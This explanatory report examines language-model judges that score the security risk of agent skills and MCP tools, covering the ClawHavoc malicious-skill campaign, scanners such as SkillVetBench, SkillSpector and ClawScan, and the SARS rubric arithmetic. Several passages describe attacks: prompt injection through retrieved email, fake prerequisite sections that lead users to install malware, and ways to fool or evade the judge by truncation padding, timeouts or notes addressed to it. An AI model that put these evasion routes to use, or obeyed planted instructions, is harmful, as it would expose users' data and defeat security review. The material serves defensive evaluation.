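# Using a language model to score the security risk of agent tools and plugins

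## Agent tools, security risk and model judges: the basic concepts

An AI agent is a language model that can use software to do things such as open files, run commands, query databases or send messages. Much of that software comes from third parties, and people download it from public marketplaces, much as they download phone apps or browser extensions. Some of it is harmful, so marketplaces, security companies and researchers now have other language models read these downloads before anyone uses them and give each one a security verdict or score.

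### What an agent installs

The smallest unit is the tool, a function that the model can call. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to outside software. An MCP tool definition contains a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the inputs that the tool expects. An MCP server is a program that offers such tools to an agent. An agent skill is a folder that contains written instructions for a task, in a file called SKILL.md, and often scripts. In the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic defines a plugin as a directory of skills, agents, hooks, MCP servers or other components that install as a unit. "Artifact" here means any of these, together with its description, instructions, code and configuration.

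Agents load skills in stages. According to Agent Skills, the website of the format's open standard, the agent loads only each skill's name and description at startup. When a task matches the description, it reads the full SKILL.md, then follows the instructions and runs the bundled code where needed. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) adds that the name and description of every installed skill go into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. A skill's author can therefore put a sentence or two in front of the model even in sessions where nobody uses the skill.

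The prose in an artifact is part of its attack surface because an agent reads it and acts on it, whereas a computer installing an ordinary software package ignores the README file. According to the Model Context Protocol blog (2026), language models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions apart from an attacker's. The protocol's specification accordingly advises developers to treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Attackers can also spread the harm over several files, so a scanner that checks each file separately could miss it. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill with a deceptive instruction in SKILL.md and a script in another file that collects credentials, where the theft happens only if the agent calls certain tools in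 a certain order.

### Capability, weakness and intent

Suppose someone publishes a skill called tidy-mailbox. It instructs the agent to find newsletters older than thirty days, show the user a list, and delete the ones the user approves. The skill cannot do this without permission to read every message and delete messages permanently, which is a dangerous capability.

Now the author tries to make the skill more convenient by telling the agent to open each newsletter and follow any unsubscribe instructions in it. This creates an exploitable weakness, because anybody who can email the user can now write instructions that the agent will carry out with access to the whole mailbox. An attacker could, for example, tell the agent to forward the latest bank statement "to complete the unsubscription".

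A different author copies the original version and adds one line that instructs the agent to forward every password-reset message to an outside address and then delete it. This is malicious intent, and the skill causes harm when used as directed, without a third party having to exploit anything.

A legitimate tool can have the capability without the weakness or the malice, and most useful tools probably do. A malicious tool needs very little capability. For example, a skill with no permissions is malicious if its documentation persuades the user to install a trojan by hand.

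A single risk number can be high for any of these reasons, but each calls for a different response: a user should know about a capability, an author should repair a weakness, and a marketplace should remove a malicious skill. Real cases show how easily the three are confused. Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, in *ClawHub Security Signals*, describe 67,453 skills from ClawHub, the marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw. They work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so they are describing their own employers' scanners. One skill copies a user's meeting notes to local files and says so openly. NVIDIA's scanner SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, while the registry's final verdict was "clean". Koc and colleagues defend both results, arguing that the high score describes what the user is accepting and does not allege wrongdoing. Another skill, a controller for Roku television devices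 by a known OpenClaw maintainer, does what it claims to do but has a security weakness, because commands can arrive through poorly disclosed channels without clear access control. The registry called it "suspicious".

These cases are not unusual. Of the skills with a clean verdict, 32.7% carried a SkillSpector advisory. Advisories for data exfiltration appeared on 1,196 clean skills and 996 suspicious ones. The rate per skill was higher in the suspicious group (3.9% against 2.9%), but the gap is small because legitimate skills also move private data. For example, an email summariser takes data out of the mailbox when it delivers summaries to a channel the user chose.

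### The ClawHavoc campaign

Malicious skills became a practical problem in late January 2026. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could then publish on ClawHub, according to *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy CERT. According to Antiy's timeline, seven attackers released 386 malicious skills on 31 January. The security company Koi (2026) disclosed the campaign the next day and named it ClawHavoc.

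The skills posed as tools such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers and YouTube summarisers, with professional-looking documentation. A section headed "Prerequisites" claimed that the skill would work only after the user had installed a helper program. Windows users got a link to a password-protected archive, which antivirus software cannot scan. Mac users got a link to a text-sharing site and a command to paste into the terminal. The command downloaded Atomic Stealer, a program that copies passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and login keys. In these cases the malware was hosted elsewhere, and the skill supplied only the instructions for installing it.

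Reported totals of malicious skills on ClawHub differ a good deal. Koi first found 341 among the 2,857 skills then on the marketplace, 335 of them from this one campaign. By 16 February it had raised its count to 824, and the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills. Antiy CERT had already counted 1,184 malicious packages from 12 accounts by 5 February, so the marketplace's growth cannot explain the difference. Antiy's count is probably higher partly because it covered ClawHub's whole history, including packages already taken down. A separate audit, *ClawdPwned*, judged only 49 of 2,556 skills likely to be malicious.

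It is unclear how much the ClawHavoc campaign shows about scanners, because accounts differ on whether ClawHub was using them at the time. Hossain and colleagues write that the 1,184 skills got in despite official vetting tools. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, writes that the February findings prompted ClawHub to add VirusTotal, which runs files through dozens of antivirus engines, and its own reviewer, ClawScan. Antiy's description of the open upload policy fits Unit 42's account better. The campaign therefore mostly shows what happens in a marketplace with hardly any screening.

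A signature scanner compares files with known malicious patterns, and the argument against it has to rest on that method. *SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) mainly objects that an attack written in plain English has no pattern in the code to match. This seems right for a new or reworded attack. It is less persuasive for later copies of the same fake prerequisite, which a simple text rule could probably have caught once somebody had seen the first.

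Koi, which sells an automated alternative, said that manual review cannot keep up once a marketplace passes about 2,000 skills. A simple calculation supports this view. At ten minutes per skill, reviewing the 67,453 skills that ClawHub listed on 31 May just once would take more than 11,000 hours, not counting updates.

ClawScan uses a language model to reach its verdicts, so it can read prose, but it has not closed the gap. Unit 42 found five harmful skills that ClawHub had left unblocked between February and May 2026, with both VirusTotal and ClawScan in place. One of them had a ClawHavoc-style fake prerequisite and a "Pass" from ClawHub's automated audit until mid-May.

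### What a model judge returns

A model judge is a language model used to grade an artifact. The method, known as "LLM-as-a-judge", dates from around 2023, when researchers comparing chatbots began using a strong model to grade other models' answers as a cheap substitute for human raters. In security scoring, the prompt contains the artifact and a description of what counts as risky, and the answer can take several forms.

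The coarsest output a judge can give is a verdict, such as benign, suspicious or malicious. A judge can also assign a level on each of several criteria. For example, it might give tidy-mailbox 3 out of 3 for the irreversibility of its actions and 0 or 1 for how many people besides the user it could hurt. A formula can then combine the levels into a composite score, such as SkillVetBench's Skill Agentic Risk Score (SARS), which runs from 0 to 10. SkillVetBench reports SARS next to a score under CVSS, the standard severity scale for software vulnerabilities. Most judges also give written reasons, and SkillVetBench instructs its judge to include the offending passage with each finding.

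Many systems also ask the judge to state its confidence, which it generates as text like the rest of its answer. SkillVetBench uses a number between 0 and 1, while ClawScan uses words and reported high confidence on 87.1% of ClawHub's skills. A confidence of 0.9 doesn't show that nine in ten such verdicts are correct unless someone has compared stated confidence with actual accuracy and found that they match. Hossain and colleagues call their confidence values "calibrated" but explain that they mean only that the number tracks the judge's stated certainty. They have not yet compared it with actual accuracy.

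### Reliability, validity and auditability

Reliability is how closely scores agree when the same judge or another repeats the scoring. Validity is how well a score measures the risk it is meant to measure. Auditability is how fully an outsider can reconstruct and contest the reasons for a score. A score can easily have one of these properties and lack another.

A judge that rated every artifact able to delete something as "High", and published no explanation, would give tidy-mailbox the same rating every time. That rating would be perfectly reliable but useless as a measure of malice, and outsiders couldn't see the reason for it.

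Another judge publishes its criteria, the lines it relied on and its arithmetic. On half its runs, however, it misreads "delete whatever the user approves" as deletion without approval. Its scores are neither reliable nor valid, but they are auditable, so the skill's author can point to the misread line and appeal.

A judge's scores can be valid on average but unreliable. For example, a judge that gives no reasons might score tidy-mailbox at levels that jump between 1 and 3 from run to run, while the average over fifty runs settles on the correct 2. Any single score is then a poor guide. According to classical test theory, the correlation between a score and the quantity it should track cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. If two runs over the same artifacts correlate at 0.49, one run can correlate with true risk at 0.7 at best.

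Agreement between judges does not show that their verdicts are valid. ClawScan's verdicts come from a language model, and SkillSpector uses one for part of its analysis. Koc and colleagues warn that the two may agree because they share this method, in which case their agreement is not independent confirmation. For the same reason, they call ClawScan's verdicts silver labels, meaning labels that an automated system produced and no person has confirmed.

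### Recall, false-positive rate and precision

Validity becomes measurable once there is a set of artifacts whose true status people have established. Suppose a judge reads 1,000 skills, of which 20 are harmful, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful artifacts that the judge flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless artifacts that it flags, 98 of 980, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged artifacts that are harmful, 18 of 116, or about 16%, so about five in six flags are false alarms despite the high recall.

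Precision depends heavily on how common harmful artifacts are. The 2% in the table is close to the share that *ClawdPwned* found on ClawHub. At the 12% implied by Koi's first audit, a judge with the same recall and false-positive rate would have a precision of 55%. On a test set like SkillVetBench's, with 78 malicious skills and 22 harmless ones, its precision would be 97%. High precision on a test set that is mostly malware is therefore a poor guide to precision in a marketplace.

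All of these figures also depend on what "harmful" covers. The version of tidy-mailbox that obeys strangers' unsubscribe instructions is a true positive if "harmful" includes exploitable skills, and a false positive if it includes only malicious ones. Published work does not always distinguish the two. *Malicious Or Not* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that ClawHub's scanners flagged 46.8% of its skills, and calls those skills "malicious" in one passage and "suspicious" in another. If a flag means that a skill is malicious, and the true share of malicious skills is about the 12% found in Koi's first audit, then roughly three-quarters of the flags must be false even if the scanners missed nothing. If a flag means that a person should review the skill before installing it, many of the flags may be justified.

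## What the judge reads and how a score is produced

SkillVetBench has a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets. Each row is one model's assessment of one skill. Hossain and colleagues explain how a row is produced using the example of windows-control, a ClawHub skill that lets an agent move the mouse, type, take screenshots and manage windows on a Windows computer. They evaluated it on 24 May 2026, when ClawHub showed 42 installations.

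### From package to leaderboard row

The platform first fetches the complete package, which according to Hossain and colleagues means SKILL.md and any scripts, configuration files and tool declarations. A parser splits the package into segments, labels each one as instructions, code, configuration or tools, and joins them in that order. It also normalises whitespace and comments, but Hossain and colleagues don't explain what normalising a comment involves. Attackers can hide instructions in comments, so a parser that stripped comments would remove the hidden instructions before the judge saw them.

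The labelled text then goes into a fixed prompt with four parts. The first part gives the model the role of a senior cybersecurity researcher and defines benign, suspicious and malicious. The second is a rubric with the written levels for the five SARS criteria and the categories of vulnerability to look for. The third is the artifact, and the fourth is the required answer format.

Hossain and colleagues use the same model and prompt template for every part of an evaluation, from identifying a skill's stated purpose to choosing the verdict, so that the results for each skill are consistent. But one misreading can affect all of those results. If the judge wrongly concludes that windows-control uploads its screenshots, several criterion levels and the verdict will probably rise together, and their agreement will look like corroboration.

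The default judge is Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a downloadable model with about 14 billion parameters that Alibaba released in 2024. It produced 979 of the 1,299 evaluations that were on the leaderboard on 24 May. Three other downloadable models produced the rest, and each row lists the model that produced it.

Hossain and colleagues run the judge at a low temperature to make its answers more repeatable. A language model writes by picking each next token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to probabilities that it has just computed. The decoding software first raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. SkillVetBench uses T = 0.2, so the power is 5. Suppose the model is split 60–40 between level 2 and level 3 on some criterion. The chance that it writes 2 is then

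0.6⁵ / (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵) ≈ 0.88.

A 70–30 split between two levels becomes 98.6–1.4. A second setting, top_p = 0.9, limits the choice to the likeliest tokens that together reach 90%. It is usually applied after the first setting, in which case it removes the less likely level entirely. The two settings make the scores steadier, but a published 2 doesn't show whether the model gave that level a slightly higher probability than the alternative or a much higher one.

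The model returns its answer as JSON, a text format that other programs can read. The answer contains an overall risk level, a level for each SARS criterion, a category for each CVSS metric and a list of findings. Each finding includes the offending passage, an attack scenario and a suggested repair. Ordinary code, not the model, calculates the SARS and CVSS scores from the levels and categories the model chose.

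The order of these fields may affect the result. In the printed template, the overall risk, the number of vulnerabilities and all the levels come before the findings, and the prompt forbids any text before the JSON. A model generates text in order, so if it follows the template, it gives a score before writing down any evidence. Its explanations may then just justify levels it has already picked. Putting the findings first would be an easy change and would let the model use them when choosing the levels.

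The platform then publishes the row, and it repeats the evaluation if the skill's version or the selected model changes. A skill counts as "vulnerable" if its overall risk is Medium or higher. The model picks this overall risk from five options in the template, and Hossain and colleagues give no formula for deriving it from SARS or CVSS. The leaderboard's main statistic, 509 vulnerable results out of 1,299, therefore seems to rest on the model's summary judgement. For windows-control, the judge reported seven findings and classified the skill as malicious with high confidence. ClawHub classified the same skill as suspicious with medium confidence in its own review.

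### Which files reach the model

SkillVetBench is not entirely clear about whether its judge reads the scripts. The main text says it does, but the printed template lists only "one agent-skill artifact (SKILL.md)" for the model to evaluate. The reproducibility notes describe the input the same way, and the case study names a single file, windows-control.md. One of the critical findings concerns a command that runs a script, screenshot.py, but the judge could have found that command in the instructions without seeing the script.

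The template also lists 15 categories of vulnerability, while the main text has seven, and its answer format has no field for the three-way verdict or the confidence value. Hossain and colleagues describe the template as abridged and point to their public code for the full version, so these mismatches may be due to careless editing. Still, readers have to check the code to find out what the judge saw.

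For most skills, it makes no difference whether the judge reads files besides SKILL.md. In the ClawHub data that Koc and colleagues released, only 19.7% of skills include any other file, and 10.1% include code. But attackers choose which files to include in a malicious skill. If they learn that a judge reads only SKILL.md, they can write harmless instructions there and put the code for the theft in a script.

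Some scanners read very little by design. MCPBundles, a directory of MCP servers, examines only the names, descriptions, input schemas and annotations of a server's tools, and it never calls a tool. According to MCPBundles' *How We Score MCP Server Security*, this makes it safe to scan an obviously hostile server. This approach also suits remote servers, whose code runs on somebody else's computer where a scanner can't inspect it. However, the scanner has to trust the metadata unless the metadata contradicts itself. It can flag a tool called "delete" that is labelled read-only, but it will miss a tool called "fetch" that quietly deletes files.

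Cisco's skill-scanner, by contrast, uses a language model only after several other steps, and only if the user switches it on. According to Cisco's *Architecture*, the program first searches the skill's folders for files, unpacks any archives, classifies the files, and compares compiled Python code with the source it supposedly came from. The model is also optional in some other scanners, so a report from one of them doesn't by itself show that a model read anything.

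### What the model is allowed to decide

In SkillVetBench the judge decides alone. MCPX, Lunar.dev's commercial product for managing a company's MCP servers, has one score that works similarly and another that uses no model. According to Lunar.dev's *Risk Scoring*, as of version 1.1 every tool in the catalog gets an instant score from fixed patterns. The score depends on the tool's action, its category and any red-flag phrases in its description. The weight for the action runs from 1 for something like listing items to 100 for destroying them. This score measures what a tool can do, so the honest and malicious versions of tidy-mailbox would both score badly because both delete email. Before an administrator promotes a server to the company's catalog, a language model also applies a rubric and gives each tool a score from 0 to 100 with a written reason. Lunar.dev calls this stage sandbox analysis,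 but it doesn't provide the rubric or explain whether the model sees the tool running.

MCPBundles gives its model less power. As of May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 ran beside the fixed checks and could add to their findings. It was meant to catch what those checks miss, such as a tool description containing an instruction for the agent to always include a certain link in its summaries. It also received the server's name and host address, so it could detect a tool labeled as one company's but running on another's server.

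SkillSpector uses a model mainly to remove findings. NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* describes a first stage that uses fixed rules to find known patterns in all of a skill's files, and an optional second stage in which a model considers context and filters out false positives. The model can also add findings, because one check has it compare the skill's description with its code. ClawHub's *Git Release Notes*, the page for a skill that writes release notes, shows such a finding with High severity and 95% confidence. The page also advises against running the skill's helper on untrusted repositories until its author fixes a bug.

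SkillSpector calculates its final score by adding points for each finding. In the version NVIDIA documented in May, a critical finding added 50 points, a high one 25, a medium one 10 and a low one 5, and the total rose by 30% if the skill contained executable scripts. Any score above 50 came with the recommendation "do not install". Five medium findings in a skill with a script therefore produced 65 points and that recommendation, even if no single finding was serious. NVIDIA's own sample report doesn't match these rules. It lists two high findings in a skill with a script, which should give 65, but it shows 78. A medium finding missing from the list would account for the difference exactly. Since then, SkillSpector has grown from 64 patterns in 16 categories to 68 in 17, according to NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation*, and fixed rules remain the default.

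ClawScan, ClawHub's own reviewer, gives its model the results of VirusTotal, SkillSpector and a set of static code checks, along with the skill's provenance and metadata and the marketplace's moderation records. The model weighs this evidence and returns one verdict and a "Skill Card", a document describing the skill and its risks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced the verdict for 99.6% of the skills in Koc and colleagues' data.

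Of the 206 skills that ClawScan's model classified as malicious, 50 had no positive result from any of the three scanners. Koc and colleagues attribute those 50 verdicts to provenance, metadata and moderation records, so someone who has only the skills' files can't reproduce them. A "malicious" verdict can also reflect marketplace policy. ClawScan gave one to a browser-automation skill that openly promotes getting past CAPTCHAs and bot detection, although Koc and colleagues point out that the person who installs it isn't necessarily the victim.

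| Scanner | What the model receives | What the model does | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillVetBench | The skill's files, or perhaps only SKILL.md | Decides alone | Criterion levels, findings, verdict |
| MCPX, second score | MCP tools under evaluation | Applies a rubric | 0–100 and a written reason for each tool |
| MCPBundles | Tool metadata, server name and host | Adds findings | Findings tied to published threat lists |
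| SkillSpector | Skill content and findings from fixed rules | Removes findings, adds some | 0–100 and a recommendation |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | Skill content and a summary of earlier results | Adds findings; an optional second pass removes some | Findings with severities |
| ClawScan | Three scanners' results, provenance, moderation records | Weighs the evidence | One verdict and a Skill Card |

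Whether the judge can remove findings or only add them matters most when someone is trying to fool it. A skill's author can write text aimed at the judge, for example by claiming in a note that a security team has already approved the network calls. If the judge can only add findings, a successful trick suppresses its own findings but leaves the fixed rules' results in place. If it can remove findings, the same note could make it discard a correct one. NVIDIA says that SkillSpector's prompt includes protections against such manipulation. The drawback of a judge that can only add findings is that it can't remove the false alarms that fixed rules produce, and users who see too many false alarms stop reading them.

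Designers also have to decide whether to give the model other tools' findings. Cisco's scanner gives its model a list of the skill's files, the most serious findings so far, and any files whose contents don't match their type. The last item is valuable because a model that reads only text could not detect that a supposed image is really a program. But a false alarm in the prompt may bias the model, so if its result then matches the earlier tool's, the match is weak evidence. MCPBundles avoids most of this problem by running its judge and its fixed rules in parallel.

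### When the judge does not finish

A large skill can exceed the amount of text a model can read at once. When this happens, SkillVetBench cuts part of the skill and logs the cut. Hossain and colleagues intend to preserve the instructions, which they regard as the main threat, but they also write that code and configuration are "truncated last", which taken literally would mean cutting the instructions first. They probably mean that it cuts the code and configuration. If so, an attacker could pad a skill with harmless code until the judge no longer sees the harmful part.

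MCPBundles gives its judge 25 seconds to answer. If the judge takes longer, the connection fails, or the answer has the wrong format, the scanner publishes only the results of the fixed rules. Engineers call this failing open. The scanner marks the report with the field `llm_judge_used: false`, but a reader who sees only the final result could easily miss it. A server's operator might also be able to trigger the timeout on purpose with very long tool descriptions.

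NVIDIA changed how SkillSpector handles such failures several times within a few days in August 2026. According to NVIDIA's *SkillSpector v2.8.2* (2026), a malformed answer from the model in the tool-poisoning check could previously make the whole scan fail immediately. The new version retried once and then confined the failure to the affected batch of work. NVIDIA's *SkillSpector v2.9.1* (2026) added retries for dropped connections and recorded whether a dropped connection or a malformed answer had caused a batch to fail. NVIDIA's *SkillSpector v2.9.2* (2026) extended the retries for malformed answers to the other checks that use a model. With NVIDIA's *SkillSpector v2.9.3* (2026), released on 11 August, the scan keeps its other findings, lists the affected work as skipped, and marks the report as incomplete. This seems better than either losing a whole scan because of one bad answer or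 hiding the gap from the user.

Missing scores can change what a statistic means. SkillVetBench lists 79 of its 1,299 evaluations (6.1%) as errors, from causes such as malformed skills and timeouts. The share of vulnerable results is 39.2% with the errors in the denominator and 41.7% without them. That difference is small, but the paper's breakdown of SARS severities also puts 507 results in a group called "None", defined as "benign or unscored". If all 79 errors are in that group, nearly one in six of these apparently harmless results came from an evaluation that never finished.

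In the ClawHub data, the conclusion depends on how missing results are counted. Koc and colleagues report that SkillSpector flagged only 14 of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict, or 6.8%, and treat this as evidence that SkillSpector and VirusTotal detect different kinds of danger. But they also report that 192 of the 206 have no SkillSpector result, and they count these as "not positive" to get the 6.8%. SkillSpector flagged all 14 of the skills for which it has a result.

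The missing results are also concentrated among the malicious skills. 93% of those lack a SkillSpector result, compared with fewer than 2% of all skills. Koc and colleagues don't explain why. Perhaps ClawHub stops scanning a skill once VirusTotal has identified it as malware. Whatever the reason, the figure can't show that SkillSpector fails to detect malicious skills, and fourteen cases are too few to show that it detects them well.

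A single report can blur the same distinction. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *changelog-scan* (2026), an audit of a skill that reads Claude Code's changelog, gives the result as "Pass" and the risk level as "SAFE". Further down, it notes that the skill tells the agent to run a script that isn't in the package, so nobody could inspect what the script does. The label at the top doesn't reflect this gap, and "Incomplete" would have been a better one.

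A person reading the full report can correct for this, but some scanners feed their results straight into programs that read only the label. In DefenseClaw, another Cisco product, the scanner inspects a skill before the agent loads it and, according to Cisco's *Skill scanner*, its verdict goes to an automatic admission policy. If a crashed scan and a clean scan both produce an empty list of findings, the policy may admit an unexamined skill. A scanner should therefore report separately whether each stage ran, how much of the artifact it covered, and what it found. Cisco's skill-scanner does part of this by reporting an "analyzability" score alongside the findings. Cisco also warns users that a scan without findings does not mean the skill is safe.

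### What reading without execution leaves open

Even a judge that reads every file and finishes its work sees only the artifact as its author wrote it, so it misses facts that arise later. SkillVetBench never runs a skill, and Koc and colleagues note that none of ClawHub's three scanners fully observes what happens when an agent uses one. Careful reading can still reveal a lot. The ClawHavoc campaign's fake prerequisites, for example, were in the documentation in plain English.

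The judge can't see what input a tool will receive when it is used. The agent fills in the tool's arguments as it works, based on the user's request and whatever else it has read. From tidy-mailbox's files, a judge can see that the skill deletes messages and asks for approval first, but not which messages an agent will list or whether it will wait for the answer. A script that deletes the folder named in its argument can be harmless or disastrous, depending on the folder. Malicious authors can exploit this by writing code that does harm only for particular inputs, or that assembles the harmful command while it runs. Hossain and colleagues list both as ways to evade their judge.

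A judge also can't read text that the skill will fetch later. The version of tidy-mailbox that follows unsubscribe instructions will act on emails that nobody has sent yet. The judge can flag the skill's instruction to obey those emails, but it can't check their contents. A link in a skill may also lead to a harmless file on the day of the review and to malware a week later, even if the skill itself hasn't changed.

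Judges sometimes assign values that depend on information they were not given. The CVSS vector for windows-control includes the value "Attacked" for exploit maturity, which Hossain and colleagues explain as confirmed active exploitation. Under CVSS, that value requires evidence from outside the software, such as reports of attacks. The prompt described in the paper contains the rubric and the skill but no such reports, and Hossain and colleagues warn readers to interpret this field with the limits of static reading in mind. The model most likely inferred from the skill's capabilities that somebody could attack it, and chose "Attacked" on that basis.

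Finally, the artifact can change after the review. SkillVetBench re-evaluates a skill when its version changes, which works for packages with version numbers. A remote MCP server is harder to track because its operator can rewrite a tool's description at any time, and every connected agent will receive the new text. MCPBundles has designed a check that would store a fingerprint of each description and raise an alarm when the description no longer matches, but it had not released the check as of May 2026. The check would not detect a change to the tool's code if the description stayed the same.

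## How a rubric turns written levels into a number

To compute SkillVetBench's Skill Agentic Risk Score (SARS), a language model judge gives each skill a whole-number level from 0 to 3 on each of five criteria. The model uses judgement only to choose these levels, and the rest is arithmetic that anyone can check with a calculator.

### The five criteria

Instruction Fidelity Risk (IFR) is how easily someone can divert the skill from its stated purpose. Data Gravity (DG) is how sensitive the data within its reach is. Action Irreversibility (abbreviated AI, which has nothing to do with artificial intelligence) is how hard it is to undo what the skill does. Blast Radius (BR) is how far the harm from one successful attack would spread. Chain Amplification (CA) is how much more dangerous the skill becomes when an agent combines it with other skills. In shortened form, Hossain and colleagues define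 the levels like this:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFR | No free text affects what the tool does | User text feeds one fixed operation | User text influences parameters or the choice of tool | User text goes straight into the instructions, unsanitised |
| DG | Public or non-sensitive data | Internal company data, not sensitive | Personal data, session tokens, credentials, financial records | Health records, private keys, payment instruments, authentication secrets |
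| AI | Read-only | Changes with a clear way to undo them | Changes to shared data, only partly reversible | Deletions, sent messages, payments, published posts |
| BR | The requesting user's private resources | A bounded group, such as a shared workspace | All users of a service | Outside systems or third parties, or an attack that spreads by itself |
| CA | Chaining adds no danger | Chaining adds very little | Chaining creates a real attack path, such as reading data and then sending it out | Chaining enables data theft, spread to other systems or a lasting foothold |

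These descriptions give the judge a much narrower question than "how risky is this?", but some of the boundaries are unclear. For DG, a mailbox password fits both level 2, as a credential, and level 3, as an authentication secret. The levels for irreversibility are also unclear. Hossain and colleagues explain in their benchmark paper that the judge assesses irreversibility from action verbs and from HTTP methods, the standard commands that programs send to web services. The rubric associates POST with level 1 and DELETE with level 3. However, programs often send emails with POST, and many mail services keep deleted messages in a trash folder for weeks.

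The wording of IFR matters more. Its upper levels mention only text from the user, although attackers usually put their instructions in material the agent retrieves, such as the newsletters that one version of tidy-mailbox opens. Hossain and colleagues include retrieved text in their introduction to the criterion but not in its level descriptions. A judge that followed those descriptions word for word could miss the weakness the criterion is meant to catch.

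### From five levels to a score

The formula is a weighted sum:

SARS = (2·IFR + 1.5·DG + 1.5·AI + 2·BR + 2·CA) / 2.7

The weights add up to 9, so a skill at level 3 on every criterion has a weighted sum of 27, and dividing by 2.7 gives a score of 10. Scores of 9.0 and above are Critical, those from 7.0 up to 9.0 are High, those from 4.0 up to 7.0 are Medium, and anything lower is Low.

Hossain and colleagues work through a hypothetical inbox cleaner that searches the user's mailbox and deletes the messages matching a request. They give it IFR 3 because the user's words flow unsanitised into the search and the deletion, DG 2 because mailboxes contain personal data, and irreversibility 3 because deletion is permanent. BR is 1 because only the user's own mailbox is at risk, and CA is 2 because other skills could send out what this one reads. The score is then

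(6 + 3 + 4.5 + 2 + 4) / 2.7 = 19.5 / 2.7 ≈ 7.2,

which is High.

The inbox cleaner's score is barely in the High band. Lowering any one of IFR, BR or CA by one level takes off 0.74 points and gives 6.5. Lowering either DG or irreversibility by one level takes off 0.56 and gives 6.7. Both results are Medium, so a one-level disagreement about any one of these criteria would change the band.

At least one of the five levels looks wrong. Harm limited to the requesting user's own mailbox matches the description of BR 0 almost word for word, while BR 1 is for a shared workspace. Using BR 0 gives a score of 6.5, which makes the paper's example of a High skill Medium under its own rubric. IFR 3 is also debatable, because search terms that influence a query fit level 2 at least as well. With both changes, the score is 5.7. Readers can find such mistakes only because the levels are written down. But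 if the rubric's designers can make a mistake in a two-line example, a model that reads thousands of skills probably will too.

The bands matter more in the benchmark paper, where Hossain and colleagues use the same cut-offs to assign verdicts. A skill below 4.0 is benign, one from 4.0 to 6.9 is suspicious, and one at 7.0 or above is malicious, although they issue that last verdict only if a test run also shows harmful behaviour. Their scoring puts the inbox cleaner in the malicious range, even though nothing in its description suggests bad intent. The confirmed malicious skills mostly score lower. Hossain and colleagues report average levels for seven categories of these skills, and putting those averages into the formula gives scores between 5.1 and 6.65, all of which are Medium. This is unsurprising, since none of the five criteria measures intent, but it makes "malicious" a poor name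 for the top of the scale.

### How much the weights matter

Hossain and colleagues describe the weights as a design choice and did not fit them to data. Their two papers justify the weights differently. The leaderboard paper says that IFR, BR and CA count for more because code scanners are worst at detecting them, while DG and irreversibility count for less because they often rise with the impact ratings in CVSS and would count the same harm twice. The double-counting argument would be stronger if SkillVetBench added SARS to CVSS, but it reports them separately. The benchmark paper argues that sensitive data and irreversible actions make an attack worse but are not themselves ways to attack. That is equally true of a large blast radius, which gets the full weight.

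They defend the weights by arguing that moderate changes hardly affect the ranking, because the five criteria tend to rise and fall together in malicious skills. In their two examples, the average memory-poisoning skill, which plants harmful text in an agent's long-term memory, scores 6.65 with their weights and 6.59 with equal weights, and a Windows automation skill scores 8.0 either way. But both examples have fairly similar levels across the criteria, and a skill with the same level on every criterion gets the same score under any weights. For example, a skill at level 2 on all five always scores 6.7.

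An uneven profile is a better test. Neither paper includes one, so the following example is this report's own. A tool rated 3 for DG, 3 for irreversibility and 0 elsewhere has a SARS of 9 / 2.7 = 3.3, which is Low. With equal weights it would score 4.0, which is Medium.

Such a tool might be a script that charges a fixed amount to the user's card and sends it to a fixed recipient. It takes no free text, affects one person, and is of no use to other skills. Low is a defensible rating, since nobody can redirect the payment and the user presumably installed the tool to make it. But none of the five levels depends on who the recipient is. If the author entered his own account and described the skill as a calendar, the tool would be stealing from the user and would still score 3.3. The rating is therefore a reasonable measure of how easily an outsider could misuse the tool, but most people will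 take it to mean that the tool is safe to install, which it doesn't show.

The choice of weights can also change the ranking. A read-only search skill that handles public data might have IFR 2, BR 1 and CA 2. It scores 3.7 under SARS, above the payment tool's 3.3, but with equal weights it scores 3.3, below the payment tool's 4.0.

Still, Hossain and colleagues are mostly right about moderate changes to the weights. Five criteria with four levels each allow 1,024 combinations, and equal weights would change the band of only 76 of them, or 7%. In 40 of those 76, the score only moves from 3.9 to 4.0. No score changes by more than 0.67 points, which is less than the effect of a single level on IFR, so whether a skill gets IFR 2 or 3 usually matters more than the weights. However, 65 of the 76 are combinations that SARS rates Low and equal weights would rate Medium. In all 65, the average level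 is higher on data and irreversibility than on the other three criteria. The weights therefore mainly make SARS more likely to miss tools that are dangerous because of what they can reach and destroy.

### What adding levels assumes

The levels of a rubric are ordinal, so their order has meaning but the distances between them do not. BR 2 is worse than BR 1, but the rubric doesn't define how much worse. Adding levels treats all the steps as equal. The step from one user to a workgroup then counts as much as the step from a workgroup to every user of a platform, although the first might add ten people and the second ten million. Adding also treats a level of one criterion as equal to a level of any other, so one more level of blast radius exactly cancels one less level of IFR.

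This can give very different tools the same score. A skill at level 1 on everything uses the user's words for one fixed operation, handles internal data that isn't sensitive, makes changes that are easy to undo, affects a small team and gains little from being chained. Its score is 9 / 2.7 = 3.3, the same as the tool that irreversibly moves money.

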